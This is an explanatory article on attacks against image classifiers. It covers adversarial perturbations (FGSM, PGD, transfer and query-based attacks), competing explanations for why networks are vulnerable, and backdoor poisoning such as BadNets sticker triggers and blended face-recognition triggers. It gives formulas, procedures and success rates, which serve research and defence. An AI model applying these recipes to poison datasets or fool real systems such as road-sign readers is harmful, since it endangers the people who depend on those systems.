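# Adversarial noise and backdoor triggers in image classifiers

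## Image classifiers and the points where an attacker can interfere

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "stop sign". Modern classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rules from a large collection of pictures that people have labelled, rather than having them written by hand. Such programs read road signs for driver-assistance systems, recognise faces and screen photographs of skin for disease.

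An attacker can make a classifier mislabel a picture by adding a faint, calculated pattern of noise to it, without changing the program itself. Researchers call the added pattern an *adversarial perturbation* and the altered picture an *adversarial example*. An attacker can also plant a signal, called a *trigger*, in the pictures used to train the classifier. The classifier then learns a rule, called a *backdoor*, that makes it give the attacker's chosen label, the *target class*, when the trigger is present and behave normally when it is absent.

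Adversarial noise and backdoor triggers are easy to confuse because both use an altered image to produce a wrong answer, both can go unnoticed by people, and researchers call both "adversarial attacks". The useful distinction is probably whether the attacker exploits a weakness that ordinary training leaves behind or teaches the model a new one. Some attacks are hard to classify this way, and judging them requires knowing what form an image takes as input to a classifier, how training works, and how researchers measure a change to an image.

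### From pixels to scores

A digital colour image is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. The images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs used in much of this research, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes a file format that stores each image as one byte for the label, then 1,024 bytes of red values, 1,024 of green and 1,024 of blue. Programs usually divide every value by 255 so that it lies between 0 and 1, so researchers write a change of eight steps as 8/255.

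A classifier is a function from that list to a list of scores, one per class. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of models that resist adversarial perturbations, writes it as $f:\mathbb{R}^d \to \mathbb{R}^C$, with $d$ input values and $C$ classes. For CIFAR-10, the function takes 3,072 numbers and returns ten scores, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. The function doesn't mark which inputs belong to the ship and which to the background, and a change to any of them can change the scores.

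Papers in this field often use three datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes, such as airplane and cat, with 1,000 test images per class. ImageNet is a far larger collection of full-size photographs, and its usual version has 1,000 classes. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) has photographs of road signs in 43 classes.

### Training, and the same calculation turned round

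Training sets the function's weights, which are adjustable numbers, often many millions of them. Training uses a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the label of a training image. It repeatedly takes a few labelled images and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

The *gradient* supplies the direction. It is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as that weight rises. Subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the weights therefore lowers the loss:

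$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x, y)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x$ for the image, $y$ for its correct label, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size.

Nothing obliges anyone to compute the gradient with respect to the weights, though. In lecture notes from a course at MIT, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, set the two problems side by side. Training holds the images fixed and looks for weights that make the loss small. The attacker holds the weights fixed and looks for a small change $\delta$ to the pixels that makes the loss large:

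$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

where $\Delta$ is the set of changes that count as small. The gradient is now $\nabla_x L$, with one entry per pixel value, and each entry tells the attacker which way to nudge that value. The same software computes both gradients at similar cost.

An attacker can use the pixel gradient to alter one image without changing the model. An attacker who tampers with the training set works through the weight gradient instead. Changing $x$ or $y$ in the training data changes the direction in which the weights move, and the effect stays in the model after training.

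Mądry and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples should not be surprising. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over natural images, which does not account for an attacker who picks the nearby image with the highest loss.

### A toy classifier

A very small model shows the difference between the two gradients more clearly than a neural network can. Let the score be a weighted sum of the pixel values, a form Mądry and colleagues also use:

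$$s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_{3072}x_{3072}$$

A positive score means "ship" and a negative score means "truck". Suppose every weight has size 0.01, half of them positive and half negative. A uniformly grey image then scores zero, and raising a single pixel value by 8/255 changes the score by only about 0.0003.

Write $y = +1$ for a ship and $y = -1$ for a truck, and use the standard logistic loss, $L = \log(1 + e^{-ys})$. The two gradients come out as mirror images:

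$$\nabla_w L = -y\,c\,x \qquad\qquad \nabla_x L = -y\,c\,w$$

The weight gradient is a scaled copy of the image, and the pixel gradient is a scaled copy of the weights. The factor $c$ in both gradients lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 0 when the model is confidently right.

Anyone who knows this model's weights therefore knows exactly how each pixel value affects the score, even if its owner trained it honestly. Suppose a corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. Its entries in the weight gradient are always $c$ times zero, so under plain gradient descent its weights never change from their starting values. If an attacker brightens that pixel in some training images and labels them "ship", those weights begin to increase, and the model develops a sensitivity to the pixel that it would not otherwise have acquired.

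Real networks are not linear, but the most common kind is piecewise linear, which means it behaves like a weighted sum within a small enough region around any image. Mądry and colleagues report, only as a hypothesis, that this local linearity accounts for adversarial examples in deep networks.

### How large a change is

Two measures of the change to an image are most common. The per-pixel measure, written $\ell_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel value. The Euclidean measure, written $\ell_2$, is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The *perturbation budget*, written $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest change that a given test allows under one of these measures.

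Croce and colleagues set budgets of 8/255 per pixel value and 0.5 in Euclidean distance for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 per pixel value for ImageNet. Bunzel (2026) still used these budgets in *VanillaBench* to compare 186 defended models, and calls the Euclidean budget of 0.5 the weaker threat. It is weaker because changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a Euclidean distance of about 1.74, more than three times the Euclidean budget. Spread evenly over the image, a distance of 0.5 changes each value by only about 2.3/255.

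However, each budget allows some changes that the other forbids. An attacker with the Euclidean budget can use all of it to move one value by half its range, which exceeds the per-pixel limit. A white square of three by three pixels on a black background exceeds both limits. It covers less than one percent of the picture, but it changes 27 values by their full range, for a Euclidean distance of about 5.2.

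The choice of budget is a convention. Croce and colleagues took their thresholds from earlier work, which had chosen them so that an image's true label should stay the same. They describe resistance to such small changes as necessary but not sufficient. A slight rotation or shift in colour can exceed the budget without changing what the image appears to show. Backdoor triggers need not stay within a budget, although some attackers set one to avoid notice.

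### How well an attack or a defence works

*Clean accuracy* is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. An owner who checks only this score will miss a well-made backdoor because, as Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a backdoored model is as accurate as a clean model on ordinary images.

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ideally, an image would count only if no permitted change could make the model misclassify it. Croce and colleagues note that computing this exactly is NP-hard (in practice, infeasible at scale) even for single-layer networks. Researchers therefore run strong attacks and count the images the model still classifies correctly. This count is an upper bound because a better attack may break some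 of those images, so a weak attack makes a model look safer than it is. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, a sequence of four attacks, each run only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

Bunzel found that 98 defended CIFAR-10 models averaged 87.5% clean accuracy and 53.4% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best undefended model on record reached 99.5% clean accuracy.

*Attack success rate*, the usual measure for backdoors, is the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Not every source excludes images already in the target class. The formula in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers the whole test set. A tenth of CIFAR-10's test images belong to the target class, so by that formula a trigger that did nothing would score 10% on a perfectly accurate model. The difference hardly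 matters for an attack that succeeds 99% of the time, but it is important when judging a claim that a defence has reduced an attack's success rate to 10%.

### What the attacker controls

The closest thing to an official vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose current taxonomy is Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen (training or deployment), by the attacker's goal, by what the attacker knows and by what the attacker controls. For image classifiers the last of these comes down to five things:

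- Test images, which NIST calls "testing data control". The attacker edits the file that the model receives, or puts a physical object in front of the camera.
- Some of the training images, or "training data control". This is *data poisoning*, and the share of training images that the attacker has altered is the *poisoning rate*. At a rate of 1%, that is 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000. Outsiders can manage it because developers gather pictures from the open web and from volunteers.
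- Labels. In *dirty-label poisoning* the altered images carry wrong labels. NIST uses "label limit" for the harder case, in which the attacker cannot touch the labels and every one still fits its image; that is *clean-label poisoning*.
- The training process. Gao and colleagues describe two routes, a tampered software library and a dishonest company hired to do the training. NIST's "source code control" covers the library.
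- The weights, or "model control". An attacker can publish a doctored model for others to build on, or flip bits in the memory of a running one.

NIST adds "query access", the ability to send images to a model and see its outputs, which is related to how much the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows the system fully and can compute its gradients directly. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about its internals and has to work from queries, or train a *surrogate model* and hope that images that fool the surrogate also fool the original.

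In NIST's vocabulary, an adversarial example results from an "evasion attack", and planting a backdoor through data is "backdoor poisoning". Both are "integrity violations" because they push the model toward answers that suit the attacker. NIST distinguishes them from "availability" attacks, which make the model less reliable for everyone. Gao and colleagues reserve "data poisoning" mostly for attacks that lower overall accuracy, whereas NIST uses it for any tampering with training data. The wider sense is more practical here.

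Vassilev and colleagues also state that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and test data. This holds for backdoors planted through poisoned images, since the attacker must train the classifier to respond to the trigger and later present the trigger in a test image. But an attacker can also plant a backdoor by editing the weights directly, a route the same document lists, and this requires no access to the training set.

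Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, likewise divide attacks by timing into those at test time, those on training alone, and those on both. One of their training-only examples is Witches' Brew, which slightly changes training images so that the finished model misclassifies one particular unaltered test image. The triggers that Abbasi and colleagues survey include BadNets, a small visible patch, and WaNet, a warping of the picture too slight to notice. Grouping attacks by both timing and the form of the change gives six combinations.

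| | Test time only | Training only | Training and test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint change across the whole image | Adversarial perturbation within 8/255 per value | Witches' Brew | WaNet's slight warping as a trigger |
| Localised pattern | Black and white stickers that make a model misread a road sign | One pixel set to the same colour in every training image of a class | BadNets' visible patch as a trigger |

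The single-pixel entry is the least familiar. If every training photograph of a ship has the same odd pixel, a model can learn to recognize the pixel instead of the ship, and then fail on photographs of ships without it. Such an easy cue is called a *shortcut*.

Every column of the table includes both a faint and a conspicuous example, so an altered image's appearance does not show when the attacker acted. The stickers on the road sign come from an experiment that Vassilev and colleagues list under evasion, in which the researchers designed the pattern to mislead a classifier that nobody had tampered with. Gao and colleagues describe a sticky note on a stop sign that makes a self-driving system read a speed limit of 80 km/h, which works only because the model learned that response to the note in training. A passer-by would see paper stuck to a sign in both cases. A model trained on clean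 data would very likely read the sign with the note correctly, but could still misread the one with the stickers.

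## Adversarial perturbations added to an image at test time

An attacker who can alter only the image given to a trained model must exploit a weakness the model already has. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found small changes that exploited such weaknesses for every image they tried. They took photographs that AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled correctly and searched for tiny changes that would make it label them "ostrich". Over 64 photographs, the average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than two steps out of 255. People could hardly tell the altered photographs from the originals.

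They stated the search as a problem of finding the smallest change $r$ that produces a chosen label $t$:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x+r) = t \ \text{ and } \ x+r \in [0,1]^d$$

Here $f$ returns the predicted label, and the last condition keeps every pixel value valid. The problem is hard to solve exactly, so they used an approximate and rather slow optimisation method.

The same team compared calculated changes with random ones on MNIST, a set of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. Calculated changes of about 0.06 per pixel, where 1 is the full range from black to white, reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but about half were still classified correctly.

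### Why calculated noise works and random noise doesn't

The toy classifier that separates ships from trucks shows where this difference comes from. Give each of its 3,072 weights a size of 0.05, half of them positive and half negative, and allow the attacker to change each pixel value by 8/255. To make a ship look like a truck, the attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. All the changes then push the score the same way, and together they move it by

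$$3072 \times 0.05 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 4.8$$

The perturbation lowers a ship image's score from 2.4 to −2.4. By the logistic formula, the model goes from 92% confident that the image shows a ship to 92% confident that it shows a truck.

Suppose the attacker instead flips a coin for each value to decide whether to raise or lower it. Each change still pushes the score by about 0.0016, but roughly half of the pushes cancel the other half. The sum of $n$ independent pushes of size $a$, each equally likely to be positive or negative, has an average of zero and a variance of $na^2$. Its typical size is therefore $a\sqrt{n}$:

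$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.05 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.09$$

Aligned noise is stronger than random noise by a factor of $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. To match it, random noise would have to change pixel values by about 443 steps, but they span only 255. Trying more random patterns doesn't help much, since only about one in 16,000 moves the score by more than 0.35. The factor grows with the square root of the number of values in the image, so it is about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph, which has 150,528 values.

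*Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a review of the field by Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020), reports that random noise must be very large to fool most networks, while virtually every image has some tiny perturbation that will fool them. Geometrically, the boundary at which the label changes is far from the image in most directions and very close in a few.

### One step along the gradient

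In a neural network, the pixel gradient plays the part of the weights near a given image. The attacker wants to maximise the loss $L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ while keeping every entry of $\delta$ between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Write $g_i$ for the gradient's entry for pixel value $i$. For small changes,

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Each term of the sum depends on one pixel value only, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. The best choice is to move each value by the full budget in the direction of its gradient entry:

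$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this formula as the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), which takes one gradient calculation. It uses only the sign of each gradient entry because the budget applies to each pixel value separately, so changing one value less does not allow a larger change to another. The predicted rise in the loss is $\varepsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. The attacker then clips any pixel value outside the valid range, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) explains.

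For a linear classifier like the toy model, FGSM gives the exact worst-case perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits with an average confidence of 97.6%. Both tests used a budget of a quarter of the full pixel range, which is plainly visible but leaves the digits readable. They also changed an ImageNet classifier's answer for a photograph with a budget of 0.007, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image after that model converts the pixel values.

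### Many small steps

FGSM measures the gradient once, at the original image, and relies on it across the whole budget. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) measures it again after each small step. Despite its name, it climbs the loss when an attacker uses it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied it in detail. The procedure is:

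1. Start at a random point within the budget around the original image.
2. Calculate the pixel gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction of its gradient entry.
4. Pull back any value that is now more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, and clip values outside the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. If time allows, start again from other random points and keep the image with the highest loss.

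In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the pulling back in step 4, one round is

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi\!\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\big)\right)$$

The extra steps matter most against models that are hard to fool. Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist perturbations of 8/255. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by about ten percentage points.

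PGD can stop at a local peak of the loss and miss a higher one. To see how often this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at very different perturbations with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks. These results describe typical searches and don't rule out a rare perturbation with a much higher loss.

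These formulas describe an *untargeted* attack, which succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. In a *targeted* attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label $t$ in advance and lowers the loss for that label, so the plus sign in the PGD formula becomes a minus and $t$ replaces $y$. The "ostrich" images came from a targeted attack. The choice matters when a model has many similar classes, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet, for example, may only change the label from one dog breed to another. Someone who wants a face recogniser to admit them as a particular employee needs a targeted attack.

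Attackers can also search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, as Szegedy and colleagues did, instead of working within a fixed budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) use such attacks because one search per test image gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget. They sometimes target a specific class only to steer the search, but count any error as a success.

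### Attacking a model without its weights

FGSM and PGD need the model's gradients, which companies that offer classifiers over the internet don't usually share. An attacker can instead use the gradients of a surrogate model to perturb images, then send those images to the real one. Researchers call this a *transfer attack*.

Szegedy and colleagues tested whether transfer depends on shared training data. They split MNIST's 60,000 training images into two halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Adversarial digits made for one network caused errors in the other only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar size. When they enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise. A network of a different design trained on the same half of the data as the original network misclassified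 98% of the examples with enlarged perturbations.

However, the surrogate has to resemble the target model. Mądry and colleagues attacked their resistant CIFAR-10 network with images made on two surrogates using seven PGD steps. Images from a second copy, trained in the same way, reduced the network's accuracy from 87.3% to 64.2%, while images from an ordinarily trained copy reduced it only to 86.0%. An attacker who doesn't know how the owner trained the model may therefore build the wrong surrogate.

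The attacker can instead send many images to the real model and use its outputs to find a perturbation. Mądry and colleagues call attacks without gradient feedback "zero order". If the model returns its scores, the attacker can estimate the full gradient by slightly raising each pixel value in turn and measuring the change in loss. For a CIFAR-10 image, this takes 3,073 queries, including one for the unaltered image. Trying random patterns and keeping those that lower the correct class's score takes fewer queries. If the model returns only a label, the attacker has less information but can start from a misclassified image and move it gradually toward the original for as long as the label stays wrong. Owners can slow these searches by limiting queries or hiding scores, but this doesn't affect images prepared on a surrogate.

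### Is linearity to blame?

Szegedy et al. and Goodfellow et al. attacked networks that nobody had tampered with, so the networks' vulnerability to adversarial perturbations must come from ordinary training. Researchers still disagree about why ordinary training causes it.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might lie in rare pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, as the rational numbers are among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that adversarial examples arise because networks behave too much like weighted sums. If the weights in such a sum have average size $m$, shifting each of the $n$ inputs by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with $n$ even though no single change gets larger. Goodfellow's group found that a network's mistakes filled a continuous stretch along the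 gradient-sign direction rather than isolated pockets. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted.

Linearity may also explain why adversarial noise transfers between models. Models trained on the same task may learn similar weights, so noise that aligns with one model's weights also aligns with the others'. Goodfellow and colleagues found that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. If each had picked among the nine wrong digits at random, they would have agreed about 11% of the time.

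*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) directly tested the central assumption of Goodfellow's explanation and found evidence against it. The paper introduced a way to calculate exactly where a piecewise-linear network passes from one linear piece to the next along a straight line. Many pieces lay between an image and its FGSM version, whereas Goodfellow's argument, taken strictly, puts both on the same piece. In one set of ordinarily trained networks, the median FGSM line crossed 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of distance as a line in a random direction. The gradient along the FGSM line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

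This rules out the strict version, but a weaker one may still hold. A relative error of that size can occur when the gradient grows as well as when it changes direction, and a growing gradient would help the attacker. The effects of small changes to the image still add up if most gradient entries keep their signs. Mądry and colleagues found some successful perturbations that pointed against the original gradient, so even the weaker version can't explain every case.

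Sotoudeh and Thakur also found that networks trained to resist perturbations crossed up to five times fewer pieces, so they are more linear than ordinary networks. This need not contradict the claim that linearity causes the weakness. What matters may be steepness, since the predicted rise in the loss, $\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, is small for a linear function that is nearly flat. The linear argument explains how faint changes can add up, but not why training produces such large gradients.

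### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

One possible reason classifiers are sensitive to small perturbations is that the sensitive directions help predict the label. A *non-robust feature* is a pattern that predicts the label in ordinary data but that a tiny pixel change can reverse. An example might be a faint texture that is more common in photographs of cats. Training only for accuracy does not discourage a classifier from using such a pattern. Ilyas and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2019 and reported an experiment in which networks learned from non-robust features even though the training labels looked wrong to people.

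*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) proves that this can happen in a simplified setting. The images are artificial and made of patches, a few containing a strong, robust feature of the class and many containing a weak, non-robust one. In the paper's simulation, one patch has a robust feature of strength 2, fifteen have a non-robust feature of strength 1, and the attacker has a budget of 1.2.

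Early in training, the growth of each feature's weight depends on the sum of its cubed strengths across patches. This sum is $2^3 = 8$ for the robust feature and $15 \times 1^3 = 15$ for the non-robust one. A larger weight also grows faster, so the non-robust feature's lead increases until the network fits the training images and little loss remains. The attacker can then replace the non-robust feature in all fifteen patches with another class's, because the attack budget of 1.2 exceeds the feature's strength of 1. The budget is too small to erase the robust feature, but the network has learned little from it. Li and Li also prove that equally accurate, robust solutions exist, so in their setting the vulnerability comes from the training procedure, not from a lack of good information in the images.

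The proof covers a two-layer network and assumes that non-robust features are more widespread than robust ones. Li and Li tested the idea on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and found that ordinary training mainly learned non-robust features. But they built their test images for those features by matching the internal activity of an ordinarily trained network, so it is not very surprising that another ordinarily trained network can classify them. This test therefore supports the idea less strongly than the proof might suggest.

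### Features that share neurons

A newer explanation concerns how a network stores what it has learned. *Superposition* is the storage of more features than a layer has neurons, with each feature assigned to a mixture of neurons that overlaps with other mixtures. The overlap causes interference. If feature $i$ has activity $a_i$ and direction $v_i$, the network's reading of feature $j$ is

$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

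The total interference from overlapping features is usually small because an ordinary image activates few features at once. If a feature overlaps with 99 others by 0.1 each, an image that fully activates three of the others changes the feature's reading by at most 0.3. An attacker who activates all 99 at a strength of 0.2 can change it by about 2.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable to attack. They used toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. An attack succeeds by making the reconstruction worse. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often features appeared together in the data. Vulnerability rose with superposition, with a correlation of about 0.99 under one type of attack, but dipped when features settled into opposite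 pairs. Training toy networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial inputs reduced superposition.

The evidence from full-size networks is less direct because nobody can measure or control their superposition. Gorton and Lewis examined versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, with sparse autoencoders, which are models that describe a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoders described the more robust versions more accurately, which probably indicates less superposition. In the network's last stage, PGD raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, as the theory predicts, but FGSM raised it only to 128. If FGSM also fooled the model, as it usually does, an attack can succeed without a large increase in active features.

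Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used an artificial task in which they could calculate the true class after any change to the inputs. Their network passes the inputs through a narrow layer, then decides which of several groups of inputs has the largest total. They derived the best attack from the overlaps between classes and compared it with the attack PGD found. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.92 and 0.97. Such high similarity is unsurprising because the network is linear and its gradient already points in nearly the derived direction.

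Widening the layer was a better test. When it had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial examples, even though the network was still linear. Linearity alone is therefore not enough to cause the weakness in this task. However, the correct rule here is a comparison of sums, which a linear network with enough dimensions can learn exactly, and recognising a cat requires a more complex rule.

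Stevinson and colleagues also give a more specific account of transfer. When the input features were uncorrelated, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred between them. When correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network, 98% transferred.

They then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer before the final scores. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.16 when it had ten dimensions. Strong weight decay, a routine penalty on large weights, could raise the correlation to 0.79 without a narrow layer. Overlap among the final classes therefore matters a great deal in compressed networks and probably much less in those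 with dimensions to spare, although features may also interfere in earlier layers. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary.

All three explanations rely on many small effects adding up in one direction, but they differ on what the attacker's noise contains. If non-robust features are the cause, the noise carries real evidence for the wrong class, and a network with unlimited capacity would still be vulnerable. If interference is the cause, the noise can activate features unrelated to that class, and more capacity should make the network less vulnerable.

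*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that training on adversarial examples makes a network abandon its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces superposition. On artificial data with known features, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. If this holds for photographs, the fall in superposition that Gorton and Lewis saw after such training could be a by-product of robustness rather than its cause. Their toy experiments would still be evidence that superposition affects robustness, because those experiments changed superposition first. For real classifiers, non-robust features seem to be the better-supported explanation for the large gradients, with interference adding an amount that nobody has yet measured.

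### From a file to a printed page

In practice, the attacker must be able to feed chosen pixel values to the classifier, and needs gradients, a surrogate model or enough queries to calculate those values. The attacker also needs the image in advance, because PGD fits its noise to one image. Universal perturbations, which work on many images, are an exception. An attacker who uploads a file to an online service can meet all these conditions. Altering how a moving car's classifier sees a road sign is much harder, because each frame is a new image and the attacker doesn't control the camera.

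To work, faint noise must also survive any processing of the image before it reaches the classifier. Saving an image with whole-number pixel values removes changes smaller than 0.5. JPEG compression does more damage because it stores fine detail coarsely, and Gorton and Lewis note that adversarial perturbations look like unstructured noise at the finest scale. Printing and photographing a picture blurs it, shifts its colours and changes its angle and size.

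The toy classifier gives a rough idea of how much of the attack is lost, assuming the signs of its weights vary independently from pixel to pixel. If a slight blur replaces each two-by-two block of pixels with its average, the aligned noise partly cancels within each block, and its effect on the score falls from 4.8 to about 1.2. If the picture shifts by one pixel, the noise no longer lines up with the weights, and the effect drops to about 0.09, the same as for random noise. Real networks tolerate shifts better than this model, so they probably preserve more of the attack. Random noise from the camera's sensor hardly matters, for the same reason that random noise doesn't fool the classifier.

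An attacker can make a perturbation more likely to survive being photographed by simulating many blurs, angles and lighting conditions and choosing the perturbation that gives the classifier the highest average loss across them. Gorton and Lewis credit Kurakin and colleagues with extending adversarial examples to the physical world in 2016. Patterns that survive a camera, such as the black and white stickers on the road sign, tend to be larger, smoother or higher in contrast than those in a digital file.

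## Backdoor triggers taught through the training data

An attacker who can add or alter training images can use almost any pattern as a trigger, because the model learns to respond to it during training, so the attacker doesn't need to search for a pattern that happens to fool the finished model.

Write $T(x)$ for the image $x$ with the trigger added, and $t$ for the target class. A model $f$ has a backdoor if, for nearly every ordinary image $x$ with correct label $y$,

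$$f(x) = y \quad \text{and} \quad f(T(x)) = t$$

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) adds that the trigger must leave the true label unchanged, as a sticker on a stop sign does. Without this requirement, pasting a photograph of a truck over a ship would count as a trigger, even though "truck" would then be the right answer.

### The first backdoored classifiers

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network or downloads a trained one. They copied random MNIST digits and lit up a single pixel or a small pattern in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every original image. They then gave the copies wrong labels and added them to the training set.

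Gu and colleagues tried the single-pixel trigger on all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false one. In each case, the network gave at least 99.9% of stamped test digits the attacker's label, and its error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. In a harder version, the trigger made the network add one to the correct digit, and this failed on only 0.56% of stamped images. They report that the attack worked when stamped copies made up 10% of the training set. They sometimes also adjusted the step size and the number of images per step, so their attacker controlled more than the data.

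Gu and colleagues then poisoned a detector for US road signs, trained on 8,612 images, using stickers about the size of a Post-it note. The detector read stop signs as speed limits 90.3% of the time when the sticker was a yellow square, 94.2% when it was a picture of a bomb and 93.7% when it was a flower. Across the three versions, average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an unpoisoned detector. However, the bomb version recognised only 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs, down from 88.3%, so an owner who checked each class separately might have become suspicious. When the researchers stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, the detector classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence.

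Some groups of neurons inside the detector were active only when the trigger was present. These groups remained when a simulated customer retrained the last layers on clean Swedish signs. The retrained model's accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for an equivalent model trained without the backdoor.

The attacker studied by Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, has much less control. This attacker slips a few images into the training set and knows nothing about the model or the other images. The victim was a face recogniser trained on photographs of 1,283 people, from a collection of about 600,000 images. In their *blended attack*, the trigger is a second picture $k$ mixed faintly into the whole image:

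$$T(x) = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

The blend ratio $\alpha$ sets how strongly the second picture shows. The attacker can use a low ratio in the training images, which a person might inspect, and a higher one at test time. Chen and colleagues used a picture of random coloured noise as $k$, with a training ratio of 0.2, and labelled every poisoned face with the name of one target person. The table gives the attack success rate for different numbers of poisoned images and different test-time ratios.

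| Poisoned images | Test ratio 0.1 | Test ratio 0.2 | Test ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1.83% | 53.74% | 97.43% |
| 230 | 5.06% | 74.70% | 99.92% |
| 577 | 6.80% | 75.02% | 99.97% |
| 1,154 | 14.17% | 93.15% | 100% |

The recogniser's accuracy on clean faces stayed between 97.7% and 97.9%, the same as without poisoned training data. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was at least 85% confident, so the usual measure would give somewhat higher success rates.

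A ratio of 0.2 can change a pixel value by up to 51 steps out of 255, far more than the 8 steps usually allowed for adversarial perturbations, but people still found the noise hard to notice. With a cartoon of Hello Kitty as $k$, the attack also worked at a training ratio of only 0.02, which changes each value by at most about 5 steps. Training on 115 images poisoned this way gave a success rate of 83% at a test ratio of 0.2. Later attackers developed even fainter triggers and found ways to poison images without mislabeling them.

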